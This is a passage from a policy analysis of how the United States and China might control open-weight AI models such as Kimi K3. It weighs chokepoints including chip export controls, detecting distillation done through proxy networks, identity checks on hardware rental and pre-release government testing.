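The Chinese government saw this as trade rivalry. On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) accused the United States of politicising technology and trade and of stigmatising Chinese companies on groundless pretexts. Some outside analysts saw the October draft similarly. In KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press report, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia calls the draft a possible response to Western controls on key technologies.

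The Cato Institute accepts that concerns about Chinese models in some infrastructure may be valid, but argues that they should not lead to hostility toward open models in general or hold back American ones. The House report is mostly consistent with this, since it targets models by country of origin. But Chinese and American models are hard to separate in practice. Anysphere's model could be counted as either, and a rule against Chinese models would have to say how much further training it takes for a model to stop counting as Chinese.

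### Controlling weights that are already public

If the United States had imposed export-style controls on Kimi K3 in September, Moonshot might have stopped offering the file and American hosting sites might have removed it. But anyone who had already downloaded it would still have a working copy and could pass it on. The Chinese draft allows for this by exempting technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives developers an incentive to publish models above the thresholds before the final rule takes effect.

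Khawam accepts this limit in a September Lawfare article but argues that export controls can still work, though only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage involving few companies or officials, where a rule can still change what happens. Policies and proposals from the same months suggest several possible chokepoints.

Amodei emphasises chip controls. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, and China makes too few advanced chips, so the controls could delay the next powerful open model, though they would not affect Kimi K3. They are also a blunt way to reduce cyber risk, because they slow harmless models just as much. The progress of Chinese developers under the existing controls suggests that the delay may be short, although Amodei attributes much of that progress to smuggling and distillation.

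A closed developer has a chance to notice distillation because it passes through the developer's own service. According to the House report, federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Better identity checks would make this harder, though they would somewhat burden ordinary customers. They would not stop a developer who did not need to copy American models.

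The cost of running the largest models also gives governments some leverage. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. A small gang would usually have to rent that hardware, and the rental company might notice the gang or have to check its identity. This leverage is much weaker against states, or with smaller models that are good enough for phishing and breaking into careless organisations.

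The most effective point to intervene is just before publication, when the developer still holds the only copies. A government could test the model and delay or forbid its release if the results were bad enough. Congress or the administration could impose this on US developers, but not on Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Webster writes that the Chinese government certainly could stop its companies from releasing weights. China's October draft would require a licence before release but grant it automatically.
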